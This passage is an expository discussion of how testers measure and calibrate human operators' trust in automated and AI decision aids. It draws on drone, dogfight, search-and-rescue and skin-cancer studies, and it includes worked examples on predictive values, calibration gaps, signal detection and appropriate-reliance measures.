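*Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) reports how researchers ranked three of these acts in the tornado rescue simulation that Hartzler and colleagues ran. Accepting a recommendation unread counted as high trust, reviewing it first as moderately low trust, and rejecting it as very low trust. This ranking is a reasonable measure of how much people trusted the system, but not of whether they were right to. The simulation alternated between good and poor recommendations every three minutes without warning, so an operator who reviewed each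 one was doing her job well.

Response time is even harder to interpret. Ficke and colleagues treat a quick reply to a machine's message as a sign of less trust, because it suggests the person is watching for problems. But an operator who trusts a recommendation completely may also reply quickly, because she sees no need to think about it. Testers therefore have to decide before the trial what a quick reply to each kind of message would mean. Ficke and colleagues had not yet checked any of their interpretations against trust questionnaires when they published.

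The time an operator takes to hand a task back to the automation may show whether her trust has recovered, but testers rarely use it. Suppose she takes over steering an aircraft because of a fault that clears after one minute, then flies by hand for another twenty minutes. She may still distrust the automation, or she may have forgotten to switch it back on. Replaying the recording with her afterwards and asking why she waited would probably show which.

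### Compliance and reliance

A monitoring system either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the supervisor has to decide how far to believe it in each case. Joachim Meyer calls acting on an alarm "compliance". He uses "reliance" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean holding back when the system is silent, on the assumption that all is well. The search operator complies when she sends the aircraft to circle a flagged spot, and relies when she leaves an unflagged field alone.

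False alarms and misses affect these behaviours differently. The review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reports that people who get many false alarms verify each alarm before they act, so compliance falls. People who notice many misses watch the system more often, so reliance falls. An operator discovers a false alarm as soon as she checks it, but she learns of a miss only if she happens to notice what the system missed or someone tells her later. In a short trial she may therefore learn a lot about false alarms and almost nothing about misses.

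How much compliance and reliance a detector deserves depends on two proportions. Its positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, and its negative predictive value is the share of silences that are correct. Suppose testers divide the search area into 1,000 squares and hide heated dummies in ten of them. The detector flags nine of the dummies and 21 empty squares:

- Positive predictive value: 9 / 30 = 30 per cent
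- Negative predictive value: 969 / 970 = 99.9 per cent

If a detector often raises false alarms but rarely misses a target, an operator is sensible to check every flag and leave the unflagged squares alone. A single score for how much she uses the detector would mix her doubts about its flags with her trust that unflagged squares are clear.

If the designers adjust the detector to flag fewer squares, so that it flags six dummies and only two empty squares, three-quarters of its alarms are correct. Of the squares it leaves unflagged, 99.6 per cent (988 / 992) are still empty, even though it now misses four dummies instead of one. When targets are rare, the negative predictive value stays close to 100 per cent almost regardless of how well the detector works, so testers should also report the share of targets it misses.

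The two behaviours aren't fully independent. Drnec and colleagues cite experiments in which the quality of the alarms also affected reliance. When fewer than three-quarters of alarms were correct, people spent too much time monitoring the automation. A detector that often flags sheep may also make the operator doubt it when it raises no alarm. Testers can still learn more by injecting false alarms and misses in separate sessions than by reporting a single error rate for both.

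### A target identifier for 22 drone operators

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tried to change operators' trust in a system by changing its reliability. They wanted a dependable way to raise or lower trust so that they could later study how fatigue affects it.

Twenty-two soldiers qualified to operate the Army's Shadow or Gray Eagle drones each flew one 60-minute mission in an Army simulator. They controlled only the sensors of a Gray Eagle while, in the scenario, others managed the aircraft. Their main task was to search for a high-value target in an area busy with civilians. Their second was to try out a new target identifier, which announced enemy armoured personnel carriers and gave their positions. The operator had to check each position and report whether a vehicle was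 there before the alert disappeared. The identifier was 90 per cent accurate for 11 operators and 70 per cent for the other 11. All its errors were false alarms.

After the mission, the operators filled in two trust questionnaires, one of them the twelve-statement questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Neither showed a difference between the groups (*p* = 0.77 and *p* = 0.82). The first *p*-value is reported with a test statistic of 3.0, which would normally mean a clear difference, so one of the two must be a misprint. The misprint is probably the statistic, because Wilson and colleagues put the overall effect at less than 0.2 standard deviations.

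The groups did differ on two individual statements. Operators with the better identifier agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently (by 0.91 points) and that they would believe the system rather than themselves when uncertain (by 1.36 points). This is weak evidence, because researchers who test statements one at a time will find some differences by chance.

Wilson and colleagues also recorded what the operators did, such as how often they clicked on a suggested target, but their report gives no figures for use, so readers can't tell whether operators used the worse identifier less. Clicks would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the briefing told operators to check every alert, so they had to click just as often whether or not they trusted the identifier.

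The study may have found no difference in trust because it had too few participants. The pandemic stopped recruitment short of the planned 34, and with 11 in each group the chance of detecting even the large effect the researchers expected (one standard deviation) was only about 60 per cent. The operators may also have found the worse identifier good enough. According to Drnec and colleagues, most people keep using automation as long as its errors are predictable and occur no more than about 30 per cent of the time. A false alarm also required little more from these operators than a glance at an empty spot.

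The operators were also tired, as their day had begun at about 5.30 in the morning and most arrived for the experiment at about six in the evening. When Wilson and colleagues sorted them by fatigue, the most tired group showed the largest gap in trust between the two identifiers (5.02 points, against 1.38 and 0.41 in the less tired groups). The researchers conclude that tired operators pay more attention to a system's accuracy. But dividing 22 people among three levels of fatigue and two identifiers leaves fewer than four per group on average, so one or two unusual people could have produced the pattern. The researchers' more cautious conclusion, that the unmodified method did not change trust, has better support.

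### When stated trust and use diverge

A later experiment at the same laboratory reports figures for automation use. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 Army aviators track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time in a simulator. The aviators could hand any of these tasks to the automation whenever they liked or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. Each aviator completed four five-minute trials, two with the automation set to 70 per cent reliability and two with 90 per cent, and rated their trust after each trial.

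Neither the ratings nor a questionnaire about the aviators' general tendency to trust machines predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they delegated tasks unprompted or whether they followed prompts. Even the automation's reliability made no significant difference to how much they used it.

The type of task mattered much more. Out of 68 opportunities for each task (17 people in four trials), the aviators delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Workload mattered too, because they were more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed prompts and 15.9 when they did not. (Ranes and colleagues call following a prompt "compliance" and the time spent with automation on "reliance", so their terms differ from Meyer's.)

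Trust may still affect use despite this result. With 17 people, a correlation between average trust and average use has to be almost 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The aviators also had only their score at stake, and trust is supposed to matter when people have something to lose. Finally, they rated the automation as a whole, although they used it very differently for each task. Separate ratings for tracking and communications might have predicted use better.

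But other researchers have found similar gaps between reported trust and behaviour, in both directions. Drnec and colleagues cite one experiment in which people reported high trust in the automation but chose manual control. They also cite experiments in which people said they had little trust in a poor system but used it anyway, particularly under high workload.

#### Should testers stop measuring trust?

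Drnec and colleagues argue from such cases that research should move from trust to behaviour. They say that researchers mostly study trust to predict and improve how people use automation. But two people with the same trust may act differently, because perceived risk, self-confidence, workload and personality also affect what they do, so measuring an operator's trust at some moment isn't enough to predict what she will do next. Researchers can observe her behaviour directly, without guessing at her motives. Drnec and colleagues also want to study the decision just before each act, since a mistake can't be prevented once she has made it. They accept that trust influences use and expect research on it to continue, but doubt that this research will soon help anyone manage a working team.

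This is a good argument against substituting a trust score for a log, but a less convincing one for dropping the score altogether. Trust may be a poor predictor by itself and still improve a prediction that already accounts for workload and self-confidence. Testers also want to know why people use a system as they do, not just how much they will use it. Ficke and colleagues chose a trust scale with several items partly because such scales help explain why people trust a system as much as they do. Suppose two search operators stop accepting the detector's flags over forest. One has seen it flag three tree stumps in a row, and the other has new orders to search forest by eye. Their logs look the same, but a better detector would change only the first operator's behaviour.

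Trust ratings might also give early warning that an operator will use a system less. An operator whose procedure tells her to accept every flag will keep accepting them while her trust falls. If her unit then relaxes the procedure, her use of the detector may drop sharply within a day, and the earlier log would give no sign of it. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A test would follow operators whose workload and instructions stay the same, and check whether their trust falls before their use does.

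Studies differ on whether trust ratings match behaviour. Ranes and colleagues found no link between ratings and use, but in the tornado simulation the CONS ratings matched whether people accepted or rejected recommendations. The timing of the questions may explain the difference. The aviators gave one overall rating after each trial, while the tornado participants rated their trust every 30 to 60 seconds, close to the decisions that the researchers compared with the ratings. For now, testers have good reason to collect both ratings and logs, and to investigate when the two differ.

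### Gaze, heart rate, skin and brain signals

Researchers have also tried to estimate trust from body signals, which would allow continuous measurement without asking the person questions. These studies all follow roughly the same procedure. A sensor records a signal, and software reduces it to a few numbers, called features. The researchers then fit a statistical model that links the features to a label, usually the person's own trust rating.

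A model fitted to trust ratings reproduces their errors, so it will miss doubts that operators don't report. It can also score well just by learning the habits of the people whose data was used to fit it. Testers therefore need to know mainly how accurate it is on other people, because the next operator will be one of them.

Gibbs and colleagues analysed gaze data from 22 people in the tornado simulation, recorded by an eye tracker below the screen. They mapped each person's gaze in the 30 seconds before each trust rating, and divided each person's ratings into high and low at that person's median. They excluded six other people whose ratings hardly varied. On average, gaze was more scattered before low ratings and more concentrated before high ones, which fits the idea that people who doubt a system look around to check it.

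Gibbs and colleagues then fitted a separate model for each person and tested it on data from the same person. The best one was right 76 per cent of the time, and they call the approach reliable. But this model also caught every case of low trust (a recall of 1.00), and 76 per cent of its "low trust" labels were correct (a precision of 0.76). Those three figures can occur together only if the model labelled practically every case "low trust". Always giving that answer, without using the gaze data, would have done as well. The other models were slightly less accurate. For people whose data was not used in fitting, they report only that their model "did not perform well".

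Ficke and colleagues describe the usual way to infer trust from heart rate and skin conductance. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, and software uses the recording to calculate heart rate, its variability, or how closely team members' heart rates rise and fall together. A skin sensor measures how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweat. Software counts the peaks after a machine makes a mistake and compares them with the person's baseline. Earlier studies found that both kinds of measure tend to rise when trust falls. Ficke and colleagues planned to compare the signals with an eight-item trust scale and with a single question asked every ten minutes, but had no accuracy figures yet. They treat the signals only as markers of when trust may have shifted, to be read alongside behaviour and ratings.

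Brain signals have produced the most impressive accuracy figures. Gibbs and colleagues cite a 2016 driving study by Hu and colleagues that classified trust correctly in 71 per cent of responses, using skin conductance and nine electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They also cite Choo and Nam, who in 2022 reported 94 per cent from EEG alone in a system monitoring task. A tester can't tell how well these methods would work on a new operator without knowing whether the figures come from people the classifier wasn't trained on. An electrode cap is also harder to wear under a flight helmet than an eye tracker is to fix below a screen.

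Richardson, Buchner and colleagues argue in *Psychophysiological Models of Cognitive States Can Be Operator-Agnostic* that a model of trust, workload and situation awareness can work for new operators without being fitted to each one. Other work combines body signals with measures embedded in the person's task, as in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025). If a model does need fitting to each operator, that person first has to rate their trust many times, so the sensor can fill the gaps between ratings but can't replace them.

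A 2023 systematic review by Ranes and three other colleagues compared ratings, behaviour and body signals as measures of trust for use in military flight medicine. According to Ranes and colleagues' summary, the review rated behavioural measures highest for quality and suitability, and particularly recommended five: following the system's recommendations, delegating tasks to it, overriding it, leaving it alone, and response time. Several body signals were also practical to collect, but all measured arousal, or how physically activated a person is. Ranes and colleagues consider arousal closer to stress than to trust, so they left such signals out of their own analysis.

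### Pilots and an AI in a dogfight

The most ambitious attempt to measure trust this way was part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to develop AI that can fly an aircraft in a dogfight, or close-range air combat. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a presentation by an engineer at the software company SoarTech, describes a setup in which the AI flies the aircraft while the pilot, who can take over at any time, is also busy with other tasks. This setup is better for measuring trust than most laboratory tasks, because a pilot who keeps checking the AI has less time for the other tasks.

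Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that SoarTech led the first phase, with help from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. The team modelled trust from pilots' interactions with the system and from physiological data. According to Taylor, the interactions included taking over control and paying attention to other tasks, while the sensors measured heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements.

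The Iowa laboratory continued the work in flight, using an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. According to the trade article *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot in the cockpit carried them out. This was a sensible precaution, but it also changed what the pilots had to trust. A pilot who knows that a human is handling the controls has less reason to worry about a dangerous manoeuvre, so her calm may reflect trust in the safety pilot rather than in the AI.

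Highland, Schnell and colleagues (*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, 2022) tested possible measures of trust on nine evaluation pilots. Each pilot monitored an autonomous agent in live-flight dogfight scenarios while working on a separate mission task. The researchers identified three potential indicators of trust: how the pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it, and their mental workload, estimated in real time. They compared these with conventional trust ratings. They say future work still has to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust.

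Without that step, the indicators are of limited use to a tester, because a pilot who never disengages the AI may have judged it correctly or may have stopped paying attention. DARPA also considered miles per disengagement, a measure from self-driving cars. It has the same weakness, since it rises both when the AI gets better and when the pilot gets careless. Another limitation is that the trials used evaluation pilots, who are probably quicker to look for faults than most pilots in an ordinary squadron.

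A later experiment, which DARPA partly funded through ACE, tried to change pilots' attention as well as measure it. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust during live combat manoeuvres, again with autonomy that only appeared to be in control. Pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload when a system guided their attention.

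The better performance is encouraging, but the higher trust is a good result only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. Taylor similarly points out that, to calibrate trust, a display must sometimes lead the pilot to trust the system less. It's also unclear why trust rose. The pilots may have learned more about the autonomy, or just felt better about it because they were less busy.

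### Separating trust from workload and stress

Heart rate, sweat and pupil size react to effort, fear, heat and physical strain as well as to doubt. In a dogfight, a hard turn can raise the pilot's heart rate however much she trusts the AI, so a model that learned to link a fast heartbeat with low trust might only have learned to recognise hard turns. Thompson (2022) studied workload in this kind of cockpit in its own right in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*.

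Researchers disagree about whether a high workload goes with lower or higher trust. Gibbs and colleagues expected a high mental load to be a sign of low trust, because people may feel overwhelmed or uncertain. In Ranes and colleagues' experiment, busier aviators were more likely to accept the automation's help, though perhaps only because they had no alternative.

Gaze is just as ambiguous. The search operator may rarely look at the detector's output because she trusts it or because she is busy. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, describes earlier research in which a harder main task made people look at the automation less often and also trust it less. They were probably too busy to look, and a tester who read their gaze as a sign of trust would have concluded that trust had risen when it had fallen.

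To separate the two, testers can vary the system's reliability and the operator's workload independently. Suppose they measure the search operator's average heart rate in four sessions, with these invented results:

| | Light workload | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable detector | 72 beats per minute | 88 |
| Unreliable detector | 73 | 90 |

Her heart rate rises by 16 or 17 beats per minute with workload but only one or two with the change of detector, so here it measures workload. A useful sign of trust would change clearly with the detector, in step with her ratings, and much less with workload. The tornado simulation varied both workload and the quality of recommendations, so its data could support such a comparison, but Gibbs and colleagues report their models' accuracy only for all missions combined.

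Even this design can't completely separate trust from workload, because an unreliable detector also gives the operator more flags to check. The extra work may raise her heart rate whether or not her trust has changed. Testers can ask her to rate both workload and trust, then check whether the signal still predicts trust among sessions with the same workload rating.

They can also compare the sensor with a record of what the system has just done, which is much easier to collect. If the detector has wrongly flagged two sheep in the last minute, anyone could guess that the operator's next trust rating will be lower. A model based on her heart rate or gaze is worth using only if it predicts that rating better than the detector's recent errors do.

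## Comparing trust with actual reliability

Testers need a record of how often the search aircraft is right before they can score an operator's trust in it. An operator who expects it to be right 85 per cent of the time trusts it too much if the actual figure is lower, and too little if it is higher.

### Measuring the system's reliability

Testers have to decide what counts as a correct outcome. In the earlier example, the detector gave the right answer for 978 of the 1,000 squares (98 per cent), found 90 per cent of the dummies, and was right in 30 per cent of its flags. An operator asked "How often is the detector right?" could have any of these figures in mind, so testers have to ask specifically about the one they will compare her answer with.

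Suppose the testers score 200 cases in each phase, using these definitions:

- **Transit**: the aircraft completes a leg of its route without straying more than 500 m.
- **Search**: it flags a hidden dummy.
- **Confirmation**: it recommends the right answer, "person" or "no person", for a spot it has circled. The operator then accepts the recommendation, or rejects it and has the spot examined again.
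- **Return**: it lands at the chosen site, or reports within 5 seconds that it can't.

The correct answers have to come from a source other than the aircraft, such as a list of where the testers put the dummies. Real missions rarely provide such a source, because nobody searches the forest on foot afterwards to confirm that it was empty.

A success rate measured on 200 cases is only an estimate of reliability, so testers should report a confidence interval with it. If the software recommends the right answer at 130 of 200 spots, the 95 per cent interval runs from 58 to 71 per cent (by Wilson's method, which still works when the rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent). Intervals calculated this way include the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests.

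As with the pass rates in the specification, a perfect record leaves some doubt. After 200 trials without a failure, testers still can't rule out a failure rate of about 1.5 per cent (0.985<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.05). Dividing 3 by the number of trials quickly approximates this limit.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Spots on the same flight share weather and light, and often terrain, so their results may be correlated. If the testers score 20 spots on each of ten flights, and results from the same flight have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 spots give only as much information as about 69 independent ones (200 / (1 + 19 × 0.1)), and the interval for confirmation widens to 53 to 75 per cent. Spreading the spots over more flights would narrow the interval.

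### Reliability as the operator has seen it

The operator has seen only her own missions, not the test record, and these may give her a different impression of the software's reliability, partly by chance. If the software is right 65 per cent of the time and many operators each watch 20 recommendations, about one in 23 will see it get at least 17 (85 per cent) right.

Undiscovered errors have a more lasting effect. The software gets about 35 out of 100 recommendations wrong. If nobody ever discovers 20 of those errors, the operator will count 85 recommendations as correct.

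So an expectation of 85 per cent can accurately reflect her experience and still be 20 points too high. Testers should compare her answer with the true rate to measure her error, and with the rate she has seen to help explain it. If she has summarised her experience correctly, she needs to learn what was at the spots she dismissed. If she has seen the software fail a third of the time and still expects 85 per cent, more results probably won't help, and testers should ask her how she interprets the failures.

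### Calibration gaps in each phase

For each phase, the testers then ask the operator how many of the next 100 cases she expects the aircraft to get right, and subtract its reliability from her answer. All the figures are invented.

| Phase | Correct out of 200 | Reliability (95% interval) | Operator's expected success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | 198 | 99% (96–100) | 90% | −9 |
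| Search | 160 | 80% (74–85) | 85% | +5 |
| Confirmation | 130 | 65% (58–71) | 85% | +20 |
| Return | 196 | 98% (95–99) | 90% | −8 |

She trusts the aircraft too little when it flies and too much when it judges pictures. These errors mostly cancel out, so her average gap is only +2 points, which makes her trust look almost perfectly calibrated. The same thing happens when testers average over people, because one operator at +20 and another at −20 have an average gap of zero.

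The average absolute gap, which ignores the signs, is 10.5 points. This is a better summary, but it doesn't show the direction of the error and it gives every phase the same weight. Under-trust in transit makes the operator check the map more than she needs to, while over-trust in confirmation could lead to the hiker's death. Testers should therefore report the gap for each phase, with its uncertainty. In confirmation, the operator's answer is between 14 and 27 points too high. Her answer for search is at the very edge of the interval, so that gap may be due to chance.

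### Resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. The aircraft's reliability varies by 34 points between phases, from 65 to 99 per cent, but the operator's expectations vary by only 5 points. In a straight-line fit to the four phases, her expectation rises by about 1.6 points for every 10 points of reliability, whereas with perfect resolution it would rise by 10.

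A correlation would not show this. Her expectations and the aircraft's reliability have a correlation of 0.93, because she gives the higher figure to the two more reliable phases. Correlation measures whether the two rise and fall together in a straight line, not how steep the line is, so testers should report the slope as well.

Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. An operator with high functional specificity trusts each function and mode according to its own record. This operator judges flying separately from looking, but gives search and confirmation the same 85 per cent although their error rates differ.

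Her answer for confirmation may also cover two different situations. Suppose the software was right at 85 of 100 spots on open ground and at 45 of 100 in forest, which add up to the 130 in the table. Her expectation of 85% is then right for open ground and 40 points too high for forest. Telling her to trust the software less everywhere would make her expectation for open ground too low, so she needs to learn that it is less reliable in forest.

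High temporal specificity means trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment. One answer per phase can't show this, so testers would have to ask the supervisor again as conditions change.

### Is expected success the same as trust?

A critic could object that these gaps don't measure trust, because the operator's 85 per cent is a belief, and Lee and See distinguish beliefs from trust, which they define as an attitude. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and circumstances then affect whether the person does. They review a rival definition by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) that links trust to the subjective probability of future events, but they did not adopt it.

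The objection is correct, but the comparison is still useful. Testers should call the result an expectation gap and report trust ratings next to it.

How much the gap leaves out depends on whether people separate expectation from trust in practice. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they barely do. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The researchers asked a representative sample of 418 people from the UK to judge an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each person saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness, and its likely accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100.

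Trust ratings correlated strongly with ratings of trustworthiness (0.93) and estimated accuracy (0.87). But people who answer three similar questions in a row may repeat themselves, and these participants were laypeople with only a small bonus at stake. An operator responsible for finding a missing hiker may well distinguish between how the system is likely to perform and how much she is willing to risk by relying on it.

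### Telling users about a model's limits

Ventura and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people's trust is better calibrated after they learn about a model's limits. Before the task, they gave five groups different introductions:

1. No example predictions.
2. Two examples in which the AI was confident.
3. Two in which it was not.
4. One of each.
5. One of each, plus a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

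The warned group's average trust in the predictions was about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was not significantly different from the average of about 0.71 in the group that saw one example of each kind without the warning. The group without examples averaged about 0.67, but its lower score doesn't show that the warning raised trust, because the warned group had also seen the examples.

Higher trust does not mean better calibration either. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and several measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the 15 cases they saw. There were five sets of cases, and the set a person saw explained, on average, about 31 per cent of the variation in the calibration of case-by-case trust. The introductions explained a further 3 per cent. The researchers conclude that people noticed how good the predictions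 were, and that experience with the AI mattered more than information given beforehand.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the same result could appear even if nobody noticed how accurate the predictions were. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70 per cent whatever they see. The gap between trust and accuracy will be zero for people who got a set with 70 per cent accuracy, and 20 points for people who got a set with 50 per cent. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though trust did not vary. In the experiment, the sets explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, so people's trust followed the quality of the predictions weakly at best.

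The researchers also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but they couldn't reliably model how it changed from case to case. Participants never found out which predictions were correct, and operators who learn what was really at each spot might do better.

A 30-item questionnaire on trust in the AI as a whole was less sensitive to the introductions than the case-by-case ratings were. The researchers also converted its scores to a scale from 0 to 1 to compare them with the AI's accuracy. This treats a rating as if it were a percentage, so the estimates of accuracy are better evidence about calibration. For the search aircraft, it would be better to ask about individual recommendations or types of terrain, and to include a control group that gets the same briefing without the warning.

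### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Expectations show what the operator believes, and the log records her actions. In confirmation, she accepted 124 of the 130 correct recommendations and 42 of the 70 wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 124 | 6 | 130 |
| Wrong recommendation | 42 | 28 | 70 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations the supervisor accepted, 42 / 70 = 60 per cent. The under-reliance rate is the share of right ones she rejected, 6 / 130 = 4.6 per cent. The two rates have different denominators, so their sum is not meaningful.

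Testers need to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because an operator can have an over-reliance rate of zero by rejecting everything or an under-reliance rate of zero by accepting everything. Yet Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that of 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance without under-reliance.

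Combining the two rates into one score creates another problem, because the score can rise when people simply accept more advice, as long as most of the advice is right. The operator made the appropriate choice at 152 of the 200 spots (124 + 28), or 76 per cent, and this figure could rise even if she caught fewer of the software's errors. Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several types of data. Adding explanations raised the share of appropriate choices by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 when it gave a separate one for each type of data. But people did not get better at rejecting wrong advice, overriding 40.0 per cent of it without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

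Over-reliance is also hard to measure precisely in a good system, because there are few errors to accept. With 70 wrong recommendations, the interval around 60 per cent runs from 48 to 71 per cent. If the software were 98 per cent reliable, 200 spots would include about four errors, so the testers would have to inject more.

### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards acceptance

An operator may accept many wrong recommendations because she can't tell them from right ones, or because she accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. In this theory, she judges how likely each recommendation is to be right and accepts it if it seems likely enough. The measure *d′* is how well her judgments separate right recommendations from wrong ones, and the criterion *c* is how likely to be right a recommendation must seem before she accepts it.

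Both come from the acceptance rates, after a function *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

*d′* = *z*(124/130) − *z*(42/70) = 1.68 − 0.25 = 1.43

*c* = −½ × (1.68 + 0.25) = −0.97

Her *d′* of 1.43 means that she can tell right recommendations from wrong ones to a useful extent, but far from perfectly. A *d′* of zero would mean that she accepts both equally often. Her criterion of −0.97 is a strong bias towards acceptance, where zero would mean no bias.

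If she kept the same *d′* but moved her criterion to zero, she would accept 76 per cent of right recommendations and 24 per cent of wrong ones. Her over-reliance would fall from 60 to 24 per cent, and her under-reliance would rise from 4.6 to 24 per cent. She would still make the appropriate choice about 76 per cent of the time, so we can't tell a credulous operator from a neutral one by that score alone.

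The remedies also differ. Sharper images, or a display that shows why the software chose its answer, might raise *d′*. Training supervisors on how often the software fails, or telling them to check its answers more often, would mostly move the criterion.

The formulas assume that the supervisor's impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. Testers can check this only if she also rates her confidence. The formulas also fail if she accepts all the right recommendations or none of the wrong ones, because *z* is infinite at 100 per cent and at zero. A common fix is to add half a case to each of the four counts.

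### When accepting is the right choice

Even an operator whose expectations match the software's reliability exactly doesn't yet know whether to accept a recommendation, because that also depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a wrong acceptance costs 9 units and a needless rejection, which wastes a few minutes on another look, costs 1. If *p* is the probability that the recommendation is right, accepting it costs 9(1 − *p*) on average and rejecting it costs *p*. Accepting is cheaper only when:

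9(1 − *p*) < *p*, so *p* > 0.9

In general, the threshold is the harm from a wrong acceptance divided by the sum of the harms from a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent.

The software is right 65 per cent of the time. If the threshold for accepting a recommendation is a 90 per cent chance that it is right, an operator who knows the software's accuracy and has no other information should reject every recommendation. An operator who believes the software is right 85 per cent of the time should do the same, so correcting her 20-point error would improve her calibration without changing what she should do. If wrongly accepting a recommendation is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the threshold is 50 per cent and both operators should accept every recommendation.

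Costs can also reverse a comparison between operators. This operator accepted 42 wrong recommendations and rejected six right ones, at a cost of 384 (42 × 9 + 6). Rejecting all 200 would have meant 130 mistakes instead of 48, but would have cost only 130. She could reduce the cost slightly further, to about 106, by using her ability to distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. With a *d′* of 1.43, her best criterion is about +1.1, at which she would accept roughly a third of the right recommendations and 3 per cent of the wrong ones.

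The organisation, rather than each operator, should decide how much weight each error carries, and the weights should differ by recommendation. A hiker may die if the system wrongly reports "no person", while a false report of a person sends a rescue team to a warm rock. A Patriot crew has a harder choice, because rejecting a correct recommendation may let a real missile through.

Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely on an automated system less when a mistake would matter to them, as with an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they judge the tone of a tweet. A simulation with nothing at stake may therefore overstate how often operators would accept errors on a real mission.

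### Did the advice change her mind?

Suppose the operator looks at a spot, sees nobody, and then reads and accepts the software's wrong recommendation, "no person". The log records this as over-reliance, but she would have made the same mistake without the software.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measures that leave such cases out. The person first gives an answer alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. Only cases where exactly one of the two was right at first count towards the measures:

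- **Relative AI reliance**: when the person was wrong and the AI was right, how often did the person switch?
- **Relative self-reliance**: when the person was right and the AI was wrong, how often did the person hold firm?

Suppose the operator had first written down her own answer at each of the 200 spots. Her answer matched the software's at 130 of them, with both right at 100 and wrong at 30, and she accepted all 130 recommendations. Their answers differed at the other 70.

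| Her first answer | Recommendation | Her final answer | Spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right (she switches) | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (she holds firm) | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (she holds firm) | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (she switches) | 12 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24 / 30 = 80 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 28 / 40 = 70 per cent. These look much better than an over-reliance rate of 60 per cent, although they describe the same decisions. She changed her mind in only 12 of the 42 cases where she accepted a wrong recommendation. In the other 30, she and the software made the same mistake. Making her more sceptical of the software would probably not have prevented most of those mistakes, but another sensor might have.

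But testers should report those 30 shared errors separately, here as 15 per cent of all spots. She might have looked again if the software had disagreed or said nothing, and a hiker at one of those spots could die whether or not the advice changed her mind.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

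Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used these measures and ten used the older rates. Twenty asked participants for a first answer. Twenty also used people without expertise in the task, so the typical results may not apply to trained operators.

Asking operators for their own answer first also changes their behaviour. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to commit to their own judgement first. An operator who does this in the test but sees the recommendation immediately in service will probably accept more errors in service. The method also doesn't fit every phase. In transit, the operator has no answer of her own to compare with the system's, because she isn't flying the route herself.

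### A benchmark for the best possible decisions

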